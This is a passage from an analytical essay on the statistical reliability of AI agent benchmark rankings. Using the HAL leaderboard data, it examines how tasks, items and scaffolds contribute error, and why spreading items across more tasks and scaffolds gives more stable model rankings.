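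Reliability is also the expected correlation between scores on two such suites with separately drawn tasks, items and scaffolds. If the effects are normally distributed, the two suites will disagree on the order of some model pairs, and the share of such pairs will be arccos(reliability)/π. This share is 35 percent at a reliability of 0.44, 23 percent at 0.75 and 10 percent at 0.95.

### Why unlimited items are not enough

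With more and more items per task, the terms with k in the denominator shrink towards zero. The ceiling on reliability is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

The variances in this example are illustrative. Let M be 4, T be 3, S be 1 and R be 0. Suppose item noise has a variance of 40, which adds 40 divided by the total number of items to the error.

| Tasks | Items per task | Scaffolds | Error variance | Reliability |
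|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.7 | 0.70 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.77 |

Increasing the number of items on a single task from 20 to 100 raises reliability by 0.08, and adding more items after that can raise it by at most another 0.02. Spreading the same 100 items over ten tasks raises reliability to 0.70. The scaffold is then the largest source of error, and running the 100 items in a second scaffold raises reliability more than adding any number of new items would.

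Reliability also depends on how much the models differ in strength. If the leaderboard lists only models of similar strength, so that M is 1 instead of 4, the suite with ten tasks, 100 items and one scaffold has a reliability of 1/2.7, or 0.37. This may explain part of the contrast with Shi and colleagues, who found that models mostly rank in the same order across tasks. Their eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas HAL contains many models close to the frontier.

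### Results for single tasks

A ranking on a single task can be used just to show which models are best at that task. A model's particular strength on the task then counts as signal, and with unlimited items, only the scaffold terms still contribute error. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of such model rankings for each HAL task, along with the reliability of ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, which they call systems.

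| Task | Items | Models alone | Models alone, unlimited items | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
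| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Rankings of whole systems, each a model plus its scaffold, have a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 because differences between scaffolds count as signal. Someone who wants to buy a finished agent can therefore rely on these rankings much more than someone who wants to know which model is better. Unlimited items would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 items.

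The low values for models alone are uncertain because each task has only two or three scaffolds. USACO's 13 models appear in only 14 model-scaffold combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. The data provide little evidence of whether the others did well because of their own ability or a good match with their scaffold, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. SWE-bench Verified Mini has the same problem, with 24 models in 26 combinations.

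For a more direct measure, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings from two scaffolds would agree if both were tested with the same models on the same items. Estimated agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.95) and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.58). The two tasks clearly differ, but agreement on Online-Mind2Web could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

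Every model solved less than 10 percent of SciCode's 65 items, so a difference of one or two items can be large on the log-odds scale. Comparisons of the published percentages are therefore likely to be less stable than SciCode's high reliability (0.811) suggests.

### Nine tasks instead of one

For a claim about agent work in general, T counts as error again, so spreading items over more tasks helps. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for a suite with one task and 0.75 for a suite with the same number of items spread over nine. By the normal formula, 35 percent of pairs would change order in a new suite of the same kind with one task, and 23 percent still would with nine.

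The published estimates on the log-odds scale are about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for T, 0.13 for S and 0.30 for R. With one scaffold and unlimited items, these values give a ceiling of 0.46 for one task and 0.76 for nine, close to the projected figures. Even unlimited tasks would raise the ceiling only to 0.82 with one scaffold. With nine tasks, a second scaffold raises the ceiling to 0.84, more than any number of additional tasks would.

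That comparison depends on S, which is estimated imprecisely. The 95 percent interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.61. If the other estimates are right, the ceiling for nine tasks and one scaffold could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.90.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the same method to safety tests, with five models, four tasks and four scaffolds. It reports a reliability of 0.25 and projects 0.51 for a design with 12 tasks and eight scaffolds. If tripling the tasks cut all the error to a third, reliability would be 0.50, so the extra tasks could account for nearly all of the projected gain. The effect of particular tasks on particular models made up 58.8 percent of the variance, which also supports adding tasks. However, the interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to confirm the size of the effect.

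Breadth can also save money. Running all of HAL costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 items per task, at a cost of $8,144, would give a reliability of about 0.71. In a separate test, they drew 15 items per task at random, 500 times, and compared each resulting ranking with the full one. Spearman's rho averaged 0.93, but models moved four places on average, and the leader stayed the same in only 83 percent of draws. A small, broad suite may therefore be enough to sort models into rough groups, but not to determine which model ranks first.

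### A check on four tests outside HAL

Hardy and colleagues also compared their results with four tests they had not used in the fit. They ranked the models in the HAL data by plain mean score and by M, each model's estimated lasting strength, then measured how well each ranking agreed with the outside tests. For the two outside tests that resemble HAL tasks, they first removed the corresponding task from the HAL data.

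| Outside test | Models | Kendall's tau, mean score | Kendall's tau, estimated strength | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 6, then 3, of 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 | 5, then 2, of 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 | about 41, then 22, of 190 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 | 5, then 1, of 15 |

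Estimated strength agreed better on all four tests, with an average tau of 0.789 against 0.463. On three of them, the improvement comes from agreement on only three or four more pairs of models, and the intervals for the differences all include zero. The consistent direction is encouraging, but four tests with so few models are not conclusive.

Both rankings in the check use the same HAL tasks, so it compares two methods of analysis rather than a broad suite with a narrow one. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine tasks, so a plain mean favours models that happened to run on easy tasks or in good scaffolds. The estimates correct for this, which may explain most of their advantage over the mean. Testing breadth would require ranking the models on one HAL task, then on several, and checking which ranking better predicts the outside results.

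### Comparable tasks and enough overlap

The projection from one task to nine treats tasks as interchangeable draws from one population, but real tasks differ in how well they separate models. When Hardy and colleagues removed one task at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, mainly because that task's own scaffold brought out large differences between models. Replacing such a task with several that hardly distinguish the models could make a suite broader but less reliable. The formula also leaves out the work of setting up a new task, which can be considerable when agents need a website or a software project to act on.

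The other assumption is that the runs overlap enough to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. If model A has run only in one scaffold and model B only in another, A's lead could come from the model, the scaffold or the match between them, and no statistical method can tell these apart without other data. HAL connects its tasks through the nine models that ran on all of them and through a general-purpose scaffold used on eight tasks. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one task, so the link between tasks depends heavily on a few scaffolds.

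The HAL data include a few-shot scaffold for τ-bench Airline that may be faulty. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, other researchers found that τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold shows the model worked examples that overlap with the airline test. If some models benefited more than others from seeing test material, part of the estimated difference in how well scaffolds suit models would come from this leak.

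### Why a broad suite can be unstable and reliable

Zhang and Hardt's trade-off between diversity and stability seems to contradict the case for breadth. HAL is diverse by their definition. Kendall's tau averages 0.22 across its 36 pairs of tasks, which corresponds to a diversity of roughly 0.6. The trade-off would suggest that such a suite is sensitive to its weights, yet Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading items over this kind of range of tasks.

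Zhang and Hardt search for the weights that most change the mean-score ranking of a fixed suite, whereas Hardy and colleagues use equal weights and estimate how well the ranking would agree with that of a new suite of the same kind.

Suppose that model A beats model B by 3 points on two thirds of all kinds of agent task and loses by 3 points on the rest, so A is better by 1 point on average. One organiser picks one kind of task at random and builds nine nearly identical tasks of that kind. Another picks nine kinds at random.

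| Suite | Some weights between 0.01 and 1 reverse the order | Ranks A first | Agrees with another suite built in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copies of one kind | Never | 67% | 56% |
| Nine kinds | 97% | 86% | 75% |

In the narrow suite, the same model wins all nine tasks, so no weights can reverse the order. But one time in three that model is B. The broad suite nearly always contains tasks that favour each model, so an organiser who can choose any weights could put either one first. If no task may count more than twice as much as another, the order can be reversed in only 31 percent of broad suites. With equal weights, the broad suite ranks the better model first more often than the narrow suite does, and broad suites agree with each other more often than narrow ones do.

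In this argument, adding tasks improves reliability by averaging out the disagreement among agent tasks, which exists whether or not a suite includes those tasks. More disagreement, meaning a larger T in the formula, always lowers reliability.

### When a reversal is an error

How stable organisers should want a ranking to be depends on what it is meant to predict. The table illustrates this with the variances chosen for the earlier example. It gives the squared correlation between a suite's scores and the strength a reader wants to know about, for 100 items in one scaffold.

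| Suite | Strength across agent tasks in general | Strength on one particular task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items on that task | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 10 items on each of ten tasks, including that one | 0.70 | 0.46 |

An airline that needs a customer-service agent should prefer the 100 items on customer service. If the organisers add nine other tasks and two models change places, the new order reflects performance on all ten tasks, most of which are irrelevant to the airline. For a reader interested in agents generally, the same reversal is more likely to improve the ranking than to make it worse. In either case, the reversal doesn't imply that the old scores were wrong.

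The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. If a company has committed to Claude Code, the ranking in Claude Code is the relevant one, and the company would learn little from testing the models in Terminus-2. A researcher who wants to compare the models themselves should treat a reversal between the two scaffolds as a sign that neither scaffold is enough on its own to rank them.

There is still a good argument for keeping rankings stable when the intended use has not changed. A developer choosing between two models for the same work needs a reason to switch, and a new task that reverses a tiny lead is not a good reason. Hardy and colleagues found that for many neighbouring models in HAL, the probability that one was really better than the other was close to one half. The data never supported either order for these pairs, so reversing them neither corrects the ranking nor introduces an error.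 Organisers could prevent much of the confusion by showing these models as tied.

High reliability does not show that a new task is sound. A scoring fault that penalises the same model on every item produces a consistent difference, which the single-task reliability calculation counts as signal. Such faults are common enough to matter on agent tasks. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate items for Harbor-Index, the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One software item required specific text labels that were not in its instructions, so a correct solution could fail. On four items from another task, the events the agent was supposed to respond to never occurred, and every run timed out. Items that every model fails waste money but do not change the ranking. An item with hidden requirements, however, can reverse the order of two models if one happens to guess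 the expected labels. Running more models or scaffolds would not reveal the fault unless someone read the item.
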